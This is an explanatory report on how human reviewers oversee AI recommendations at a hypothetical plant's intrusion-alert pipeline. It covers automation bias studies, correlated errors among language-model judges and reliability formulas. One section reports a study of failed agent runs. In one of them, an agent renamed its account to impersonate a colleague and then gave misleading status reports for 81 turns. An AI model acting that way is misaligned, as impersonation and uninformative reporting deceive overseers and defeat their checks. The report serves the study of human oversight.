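Inserted test threats are staged or recorded threats that managers mix in with the real work. Reviewers therefore see threats more often, and because managers know which items are tests, managers can tell reviewers immediately after a miss.

The evidence for inserting test cases is uneven. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold for reporting a target would. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which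 two people examine each image.

Bursts would also suit the plant better than spreading test threats through the day. For half of all alerts to contain a threat, real or staged, the plant would have to add 491 staged threats to its 509 alerts, which would take more than 24 extra hours to review. A burst of 20 alerts, half of them staged threats, takes one hour. One such burst a day would give the plant 300 staged threats in a month, enough to estimate a reviewer's hit rate to within about five percentage points. The estimate would be too high if the staged threats were easier to recognise than real ones.

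Vigilance decline, the loss of attention during a long watch for rare signals, is a separate problem. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the older vigilance experiments used signals that soon disappeared, while a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A guard watching live cameras also has to catch signals that soon disappear, and can miss an intruder by looking away for a few seconds. The plant's reviewer works through stored alerts, which is closer to the radiologist's task.

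Rotating staff through shorter watches is the natural remedy for the guard and may also help a tired reviewer. But even a fresh reviewer sees very few real threats, and in the laboratory that rarity is enough to cause misses. The plant could check whether shorter shifts would help by comparing how many staged threats its reviewers catch in the first and last hours of a shift. If both numbers are equally low, shorter shifts are unlikely to help much.

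## How reviewers judge machine-written findings

The plant's reviewer usually reads the generative model's paragraph, which recommends escalating or closing the case, before watching any video. The reviewer is therefore judging a text as well as an event. Human review improves on the model's decisions only if the reviewer overrules the model when it is wrong, without overruling it too often when it is right.

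### Following wrong advice and missing what it leaves out

A reviewer at the plant makes an error of commission if they close a real intruder's case because the model advised it, and an error of omission if they don't ask about a wet camera lens that the model's paragraph left out. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied both kinds of error in experiments on cockpit automation.

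Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment with 80 students in a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. It was right on 88 events, missed 6 and was wrong on 6. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map never did.

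Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none.

The aid still raised the overall score, from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7. Students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events where the aid was right and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If mistakes on those 12 events had done twice as much harm as mistakes elsewhere, the students would have been better off without it.

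Too much trust in the aid doesn't explain these errors very well, because the students underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, but it was right 94 per cent of the time. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation with commission errors was 0.66. But the students filled in the questionnaire afterwards, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

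In a 2010 review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated attention as central. They found that people with several tasks give less attention to the ones automation is handling, and that this applies to experts as well as beginners. Someone can follow wrong advice because they never open the other evidence, because they open it but discount it, or because they look at it without taking it in. If a log shows that the reviewer opened the video, they may still have discounted it or failed to take it in.

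Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests that the person trusts the machine too much. That makes training the obvious remedy, but some omission errors have other causes that training doesn't address.

Both kinds of error also occur outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10 per cent of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. The article also cites a study in which wrong alerts in prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

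### What a written finding adds

These experiments and hospital studies mostly involved a short instruction or a label. A generative model produces prose, which probably makes the reviewer's job harder.

Suppose the fused alert reads "person, 0.55, lens wet, permit query failed", and the model writes, "An unauthorised person approached the north fence at 02:14, outside working hours and with no permit on record." The details form a story in which each makes the others more believable. The late hour makes the missing permit look sinister, and the missing permit makes it seem more likely that the shape was a person. The sentence would have sounded just as certain if the score had been 0.99 and the permit query had worked and found no permit.

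Checking a machine-written finding also takes more effort than glancing at a gauge. A reviewer can use the video and the query log to catch a false claim in the finding, but nothing in the finding indicates that the lens was wet. To find what a summary left out, the reviewer has to go through all the raw data, which is the work the summary was meant to save. A single paragraph can therefore lead a reviewer both to accept a false claim and to miss an omitted fact.

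Nobody seems to have measured how much the prose itself contributes to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes this bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. A direct test would give two groups the same wrong advice, one as a bare label and the other as a paragraph.

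### Physicians with a misleading assistant

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how wrong advice from a language model affected 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

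The researchers gave half the physicians unaltered recommendations and put deliberate errors into three of the six that the other half received. Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the answers for the quality of the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference |
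|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% interval −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% interval −26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases. If the errors had no effect on the three cases with sound advice, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in the other three. The drop was probably even larger for physicians who read the bad advice, because only about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

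Every physician had 20 hours of training, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it did not make them immune to the model's errors. The trial also had no group without AI, which leaves open whether physicians using a model that was wrong half the time did worse than they would have alone. The physicians worked from written cases and had no patient to question or examine.

Half is an unrealistically high share of wrong advice for the plant. A reviewer whose model is wrong in one case out of a hundred has much less reason to be suspicious of the wrong one.

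### Does experience protect a reviewer?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. The 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They believed an AI system was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

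Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives each group's size and average experience. The last column below shows the score calculated for each group if 70 per cent of suggestions are right, as in the set of 40.

| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Combined |
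|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Experience clearly helped, but even the radiologists with more than ten years of practice were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The inexperienced radiologists rated the supposed system's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2 out of 10. Given how little confidence they had in their own reading, it was not unreasonable for them to defer to the system.

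The combined column also shows under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. A person who copied every suggestion would have scored 70 per cent, better than two of the three groups and about level with the third. The radiologists rejected roughly one in five correct suggestions and accepted most of the wrong ones, so the same people under-relied and over-relied on the advice during the same session.

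Dratsch and colleagues did not test radiologists reading without a suggestion, so the drop from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent doesn't measure the harm done by the suggestion. A radiologist working alone would also have put some of those 12 mammograms in the wrong category. A wrong category can be too high as well as too low, so it does not always mean a missed cancer. The inexperienced group was significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic would mean more false alarms.

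### When the pair does worse than one of its members

A simple calculation shows what the reviewer has to achieve. Suppose the model's advice is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer correctly overrules a share *w* of its wrong advice but also overrules a share *r* of its right advice. Together they are right more often than the model alone only if

w ÷ r > a ÷ (1 − a)

If a model is right 70 per cent of the time, reviewers must be more than 2.3 times as likely to overrule wrong advice as right advice for their corrections to improve the results overall. The ratio was 2.6 for the very experienced radiologists and 1.0 for the inexperienced ones. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, the required ratio rises to 19. A more accurate model therefore makes reviewers' corrections less likely to be an improvement, unless reviewers also become much better at telling good advice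 from bad.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to MIT Sloan's summary, the combination performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. It was most likely to succeed in tasks where people outperformed the AI and in tasks that involved creating content, and it often fell short in decision-making tasks.

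*When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) describes an experiment on detecting fake reviews in which the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell when people made the final decision. People who are worse than the software at a task are also likely to be bad at recognising which of its answers to reject.

Closing alerts is a decision, so the plant's reviewer is doing the less promising kind of task. But "the better of the two" is a demanding standard. A person and software together can do worse than the software alone and still do much better than the person alone, and a plant may have good reasons to keep a person in charge even if decisions are somewhat less accurate. The experiments also appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, before the release of ChatGPT-4o, the model used in the trial with misleading advice.

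### Rejecting advice that was right

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known case of apparent under-reliance. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half of the physicians could use a language model as well as their usual resources. Those with the model were not significantly faster, and their median score of 76 per cent was not statistically significantly higher than the others' 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts these figures.

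Physicians may have ignored better answers that the model gave them, but some may never have received those answers because they asked one narrow question instead of giving the model the whole case. The remedy for ignored answers is better-calibrated trust, while the remedy for poor questions is to give the model the case automatically, as the plant's pipeline already does.

Later results are mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance. Its own experiment gave suggestions during a simulated consultation and found a sign of over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues also describe harm from a bias against automation, citing the US Navy's Aegis missile-defence system as an example.

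A trial in real clinics found no sign that physicians copied a model's assessments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some physicians received help from a chatbot called PreA before seeing a patient. The researchers tried to distinguish these physicians' notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, but did little better than chance. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the two groups.

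The researchers call this compelling evidence against direct copying, but the notes would also be similar if the chatbot's output usually matched what the physician would have written anyway. The output contained no planted errors, so the trial can't show what the physicians would have done with a wrong assessment. It does suggest that heavy copying in a laboratory doesn't necessarily mean decisions in a clinic will be visibly different.

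At the plant, under-reliance could do more harm than over-reliance. Suppose the model now only recommends whether to close or escalate cases, instead of closing them itself, and it recommends escalating 8 of the 9 real threats in the queue and closing 1. A reviewer who always agrees gives the pipeline a recall of 0.80. A reviewer with the same rates as the very experienced radiologists would correctly escalate the wrongly closed threat 45.5 per cent of the time but accept only 82.3 per cent of the correct escalations. The pipeline would then find about 7 threats a day instead of 8, and recall would fall to 0.70.

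Assigning mammogram categories is a different task from reviewing fence alerts, so 0.70 is not a forecast for fence alerts. The calculation still suggests an asymmetric rule. A reviewer could escalate a case immediately against the model's advice, but would need to record a reason, such as having watched the video, to close a case the model had flagged for escalation.

### What the remedies changed

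Teaching people about automation bias partly reduces their errors. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students on the same kind of simulator, some alone and some in pairs. Students who learned about both kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. Students who were told only that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. None of the training reduced omission errors, perhaps because a warning about bad advice doesn't help people know where to look when there is no advice.

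In that experiment, half the students saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction, and they made just as many errors as the others. A reminder that appears every time doesn't show which instruction is wrong. Kahn and colleagues describe a similar attempt by Tesla, which made its alerts to inattentive drivers more prominent in a recall of two million cars in December 2023. Drivers could easily ignore the new alerts, and the American road-safety regulator opened another investigation four months later.

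Adding a second person made no measurable difference in Skitka's experiment either. This is weak evidence against having two reviewers at the plant, because the two students shared one screen and one aid and did not give separate judgements, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. Two reviewers who read the same misleading paragraph would also share a source of error, even if they worked in separate rooms.

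Showing the source data beside the text is probably necessary, since reviewers otherwise have nothing to check the text against, but it is not enough. Skitka's students could see accurate gauges throughout and still followed most of the wrong instructions. The human reviewer in Takano's hiring study had a list of true claims and still left many unsupported ones in the CVs. A better display might link each phrase to its source, so that clicking "no permit on record" opens the failed query, but these studies didn't test one.

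*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of uncertainty displays with language-model advice. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families.

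The group with the ratings scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the 14-point loss in the earlier trial, but the comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and physicians. The design can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the lights. The overall score also doesn't show whether physicians caught more errors or accepted more of the good advice.

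Errors would be harder to catch with the lights at the plant. The researchers inserted their errors into the text, where three other models with the same medical case had a fair chance of spotting them. If the permit database is out of date, every model that rates the paragraph will have the same wrong record, and all three may rate it green. A reviewer who has learned to trust the lights would then be worse off than one who had none. To catch such an error, the rating would have to draw on information the model didn't have, such as the condition of the sensors or the status of the database query.

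Explanations have the same weakness when they come from the model that made the mistake. In the financial pipeline, the false cost figure for Boeing came with a sensible explanation involving supply chains. Based on the work of Vaccaro and colleagues, Clark questions whether explaining an AI's logic and confidence helps as much as designers assume. Dratsch was more hopeful when he spoke to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). He suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but his experiment tested none of these.

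Asking reviewers to judge first and read the advice afterwards is appealing because the advice can't have shaped their initial opinion. It also gives the plant useful data, since each disagreement marks a case where the reviewer or the advice is wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot* cites recent work suggesting that language models help more when they are part of a collaborative workflow or come with AI training. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested collaborative workflows with 70 clinicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*.

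Watching every video before reading the paragraphs would bring back the workload that the model was meant to reduce. Hiding the model's advice on a random tenth of the cases would take less time, about two and a half hours a day, and would also provide the unaided comparison that several of these trials lack.

### Reviewing the work of a software agent

A paragraph about one alert is short, but a software agent (a language model that uses tools over many steps to carry out a task) can leave a record hundreds of entries long. If the plant had an agent investigate an alert by querying databases, messaging the shift supervisor and writing up the result, the reviewer would have to judge the whole investigation.

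*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed agent runs. In one, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Each report accurately described what the agent was doing, so a reviewer who read only those reports would have seen no problem beyond a colleague's slow reply.

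The median error began 18 per cent of the way through a run, and the visible failure came much later. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88 per cent of those runs, no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31 per cent of all the runs, but the response never removed the error.

The evidence a reviewer needed to catch the error was usually in the record, but it can be hard to find. Wang and colleagues excluded seven records longer than 200,000 characters, reasoning that neither a person nor a model reads that much in one pass. At 250 words a minute, reading a record of that length would take more than two hours. A reviewer with three minutes will look at the end, where the answer is, but the error is usually near the beginning.

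In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A reviewer who looked for flaws in the agent's reasoning would be examining reasoning that had not led to that answer.

The study measures what was in the records, and no human reviewers took part. Claude, a language model, annotated the records, with high confidence in only 38 of them. All the runs had failed, so the figures don't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence and succeed anyway. A direct test of human oversight would plant errors at known points in agents' records and measure how many reviewers find them and how long they take.

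### What European law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

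The requirement does not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed it, as the National Law Review reported that month. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

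In Skitka's experiment, students who knew about automation bias still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as the other participants. A plant could therefore meet a requirement for awareness with only a training session and an on-screen warning, and still have little protection against omission errors.

The Act is stricter about systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because the pairs in Skitka's study, who worked side by side at one screen, did no better than students working alone.

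## How errors in one stage depend on errors in another

The stages of a pipeline check each other well only if they don't fail for the same reasons. The same is true of two sensors on a fence or two people verifying a face match. The plant example uses invented error rates for the model and the reviewer to show how large the effect of shared causes of failure can be.

### From ten threats to six

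Suppose the plant alerts only when both sensors fire. If their errors are independent, this rule flags 8.1 of the day's 10 threats and produces 25 false alarms. The model then closes 90 per cent of the false alarms but also wrongly closes 15 per cent of the real alerts. The reviewer rejects 80 per cent of the remaining false alarms and accepts 90 per cent of the remaining real alerts.

| Stage | Real threats left | Harmless events left | Share that are real |
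|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| After the sensors | 10 × 0.81 = 8.1 | 9,990 × 0.0025 = 25 | 24.5% |
| After the model | 8.1 × 0.85 = 6.9 | 25 × 0.10 = 2.5 | 73% |
| After the reviewer | 6.9 × 0.90 = 6.2 | 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.5 | 93% |

The plant acts on about 6.2 threats a day and sends a guard to a false alarm about once every two days. It fails to act on another 3.8 threats a day, of which the sensors miss 1.9, the model closes 1.2 and the reviewer rejects 0.7. The reviewer never sees the threats that the sensors miss or the model closes, so even a perfect reviewer couldn't raise recall above 0.69.

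At these rates, the model isn't obviously worth using. Without it, a reviewer could check all 33 alerts in about an hour and forty minutes, and the plant would act on 7.3 threats and 5 false alarms a day. The model prevents 4.5 wasted trips a day but causes the plant to miss 1.1 more threats. It does more harm than good if missing a threat is more than about four times as harmful as a wasted trip, as it surely is at a chemical plant.

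### What dependence does to the total

The calculation so far assumes that each stage's error rates do not depend on the other stages. Suppose instead that the sensors' false alarms have a correlation of 0.3, which raises their number from 25 to 167 a day. The model still closes 90 per cent of them, leaving 16.7. Suppose also that the model's reports on the cases it escalates are worded so confidently that the reviewer rejects only 40 per cent of the false ones, down from 80 per cent. The plant then acts on 16.7 × 0.60 = 10 false alarms a day.

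| False actions per day | Reviewer rejects 80% | Reviewer rejects 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent false alarms | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| False alarms correlated at 0.3 | 3.3 | 10 |

The correlation multiplies false actions by 6.7. The weaker review triples them again, because halving the rejection rate raises the share of false alarms that get past the reviewer from 20 to 60 per cent. Together, the two effects increase false actions 20-fold, and the share of the plant's actions that concern a real threat falls from 93 to 38 per cent.

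The halved rejection rate is a guess, and a persuaded reviewer would probably accept more real threats too. If the reviewer wrongly rejected 5 per cent of real threats instead of 10 per cent, the plant would act on 6.5 a day instead of 6.2.

The result depends even more on the assumption that the model closes 90 per cent of the extra false alarms. Both sensors misread these events, and the model may misread some of them too. If the model closed only 70 per cent of the extra 142, because it also mistakes a deer at night for a person, the plant would act on 27 false alarms a day. If most were gusts of wind and the model closed 99 per cent, the plant would act on about 2. To find out which is closer, the plant has to run the model on the real alarms that both its sensors raise, because measuring each stage on its own test set won't show this.

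### The dependence formulas of THERP

Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate how one person's error changes the chance of another. Their best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) divides dependence into five levels, from zero to complete. Each level has a formula for the probability that a task fails once the task before it has failed, where k is the task's failure probability when nothing else affects it.

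*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formulas, which the table applies to three reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of threats.

| Dependence | Chance of a miss after a miss | With k = 0.10 | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 0.2% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 0.229 | 0.5% |
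| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 3.0% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10% |

Under high dependence, the three reviewers together miss 0.10 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 3 per cent, thirty times the figure for independent reviewers. Each formula is a weighted average of k and certain failure, with certain failure weighted at 5 per cent for low dependence, 14.3 per cent for moderate and 50 per cent for high.

An analyst chooses the level of dependence by judgement. According to Swain and Guttmann, dependence grows when tasks are close together in time or space, when they serve related functions, and when the people doing them have similar training and status. They say it is very unusual for one person's check of another's work to be completely independent of that work, and they advise using the higher level of dependence when in doubt.

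Their example of a man checking his own tax return shows why the method of checking matters. If he adds a column of figures from top to bottom twice, dependence is high. Adding upwards the second time makes it low, though he may still misread the same badly written 3 as an 8. If he waits a day, he will have forgotten the arithmetic, and his errors in it become practically independent. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, he will probably misunderstand it again the next day. At the plant, a second look at the video might catch a slip of attention but not a mistaken belief about what a valid permit looks like.

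Yang and Park point out that the percentages behind the formulas never had a documented technical basis, although engineers have used them for more than forty years. Yang and Park instead estimated dependence from errors that student operators made while starting up a simulated reactor. Eight example pairs of actions gave weights from 20 to 100 per cent, all above THERP's "moderate" level. Each estimate rests on only one or two runs in which both actions failed, so these estimates can't replace the old numbers yet. The data also come from people operating equipment, without sensor fusion or generative models.

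THERP also assumes that each task depends only on the one immediately before it, which Swain and Guttmann admit is not entirely valid. This matters when three or more checks share a weakness. Suppose 5.3 per cent of threats look harmless to every reviewer, and each reviewer independently misses 5 per cent of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 10 per cent overall, and the chance that the second misses a threat the first has missed is 0.55, the same as under high dependence in THERP. THERP would therefore estimate that all three reviewers miss 3.0 per cent of threats, but they actually miss 5.3 per cent. With ten reviewers, THERP's estimate falls to about 0.05 per cent, while the true figure remains 5.3.

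### Three common causes at the plant

In an example from Swain and Guttmann, one mistake can lead a technician to miscalibrate three instruments, because he uses the same test equipment for all of them. If he had an independent 1 per cent chance of miscalibrating each one, he would get all three wrong one time in a million. But he also has a 1 per cent chance of setting up the test equipment wrongly, which would make all three instruments appear to need adjustment. Swain and Guttmann estimate that he would then adjust the first without suspicion, but become suspicious at the second 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise he would adjust all three. That puts the chance of three wrong calibrations at 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

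A shared record can also cause every stage at the plant to make the same error. Suppose a contractor loses his job but his permit stays active in the database, and he returns at night to steal equipment. The fusion stage finds a valid permit and lowers the alert's score. The model cites the permit as a reason to close the case. If the case still reaches the reviewer, the reviewer opens the permit record, finds it valid and closes the case. The reviewer was right to check the record, but the fusion stage and the model had relied on the same one, so the check could not reveal their error. If one threat in twenty involved such a record and every stage relied on it, recall could not exceed 0.95, however good the sensors were.

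If two reviewers read the same summary, it can mislead both of them even when the underlying records are correct, for example by omitting that the camera lens was wet. Giving the second reviewer the video without the summary would remove this shared source of error, but both reviewers could still be wrong because the image is blurred.

Shared training data is harder to remove because a plant that buys models from two companies can't see how much training text the models have in common. The plant can only measure how often both models make the same mistake.

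### How often different language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

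Comparing models' agreement on wrong answers with random choice is a weak test, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would also agree more often than chance. The same caution applies to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A few of the questions were unfair because they asked about a document that the models hadn't received.

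In the Colombian study, a majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, which was better than 11 of the models but worse than the best one, at 90.5 per cent. The study concludes that voting doesn't help, but it would have helped anyone who didn't know in advance which model was best. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, and the study infers that the models collectively know the answers. But with four options per question, at least one of fifteen random guessers would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

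Two other studies measured the correlation between models' errors directly and used it to calculate how many independent judges would provide as much information. The formula is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been below one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 90.9 per cent of the time.

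Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, and deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to dependence.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models on choosing the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93 per cent, but their errors correlated at 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent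 judges. Adjusting for how hard the small models found each item hardly changed the correlation among the leading models on that test, but the experiment doesn't identify what causes the correlation.

Combining judges whose errors are less correlated does not always make their majority verdict more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small models, so combining the two groups gave the most independent information. On the same test, though, the combined group's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, against 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the combined group did better, at 71.3 per cent against 68.0 per cent.

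At the plant, these correlations would limit the value of a second model. Suppose the plant closes an alert only when two models both recommend it, and each model would wrongly close 15 per cent of the 8.1 real alerts a day. One model alone would close 1.2 real alerts a day. Two would close 0.2 if their errors were independent, but about 0.8 if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The second model would then prevent nearly half a wrongful closure a day, less than half of what the plant would expect if it assumed independence. The 0.56 comes from judging pairs of written responses, so the plant would need the correlation for its own alerts.

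Adding still more models has a limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that under a simple model of shared error, the error rate of a majority vote approaches a fixed floor as the number of voters grows:

lowest possible error = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) ÷ √ρ)

Here α is each model's accuracy, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine whether each model errs. If every model is right 90 per cent of the time and ρ is 0.5, adding more models cannot reduce the error below 3.5 per cent.

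Some published correlations overstate how much models' errors depend on each other. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) calculates that five models classifying software were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. But that calculation uses all the models' answers, not only their errors, so five models that agreed because they were all right would also look dependent. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a correlation of 0.77 between three older models' errors in forecasting events. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster, so two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have a correlation of 1.

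Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors, since a reviewer's errors would then depend on the model's even if the reviewer hadn't read its paragraph. Spiro detected no shift towards the models' biases in forecasts on Metaculus, a public prediction site, after the release of ChatGPT. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so the result is inconclusive.

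### Setting the alarm for the person who answers it

Dependence between stages also changes where the plant should set its alarm threshold. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an alarm and the operator who checks it as two detectors in sequence, with partly correlated noise. They showed that the usual threshold, chosen so that the alarm performs best by itself, is not the best one for the alarm and operator together, because the operator's response depends on what the alarm does. They expected large gains from adjusting alarms to the operator's workload.

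The person in this analysis should use two standards of evidence, one after an alarm and another after silence. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) attributes the idea to Robinson and Sorkin. The evidence on the video justifies acting if its likelihood ratio exceeds

(harm of a false action ÷ harm of a miss) × odds against a threat at that point

Suppose a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false action, and the plant again has a single sensor with a false-alarm rate of 0.05. After an alert, the odds against a threat are about 55 to 1, so the reviewer should act if the ratio exceeds 0.55, even if the video slightly favours a harmless explanation. Without an alert, the odds are about 9,490 to 1, and the ratio must exceed 95. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting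 that people adjust their standard in the right direction after an alarm, but not far enough.

To see how the best threshold moves, the plant can add up one day's harm, counting a false action as 1 and a missed threat as 100. The table leaves out the generative model and compares three ways of handling the single sensor's alerts. In the first, a guard responds to every alert. In the second, a reviewer checks every alert, accepting 90 per cent of real ones and rejecting 80 per cent of false ones. In the third, the same reviewer has time to check only 160 alerts and picks them at random.

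| Sensor's false-alarm rate | Guard answers every alert | Reviewer checks all | Reviewer checks at most 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2,020 | 520 | 960 |
| 0.05 | 600 | **290** | 780 |
| 0.01 | **370** | 370 | **370** |
| 0.001 | 580 | 610 | 610 |

Lowering the sensor's threshold is worthwhile when the reviewer has enough time, because false alarms then do little harm. When the same reviewer is short of time, the lower threshold more than doubles the harm. An engineer therefore can't choose between the thresholds by studying the sensor alone.

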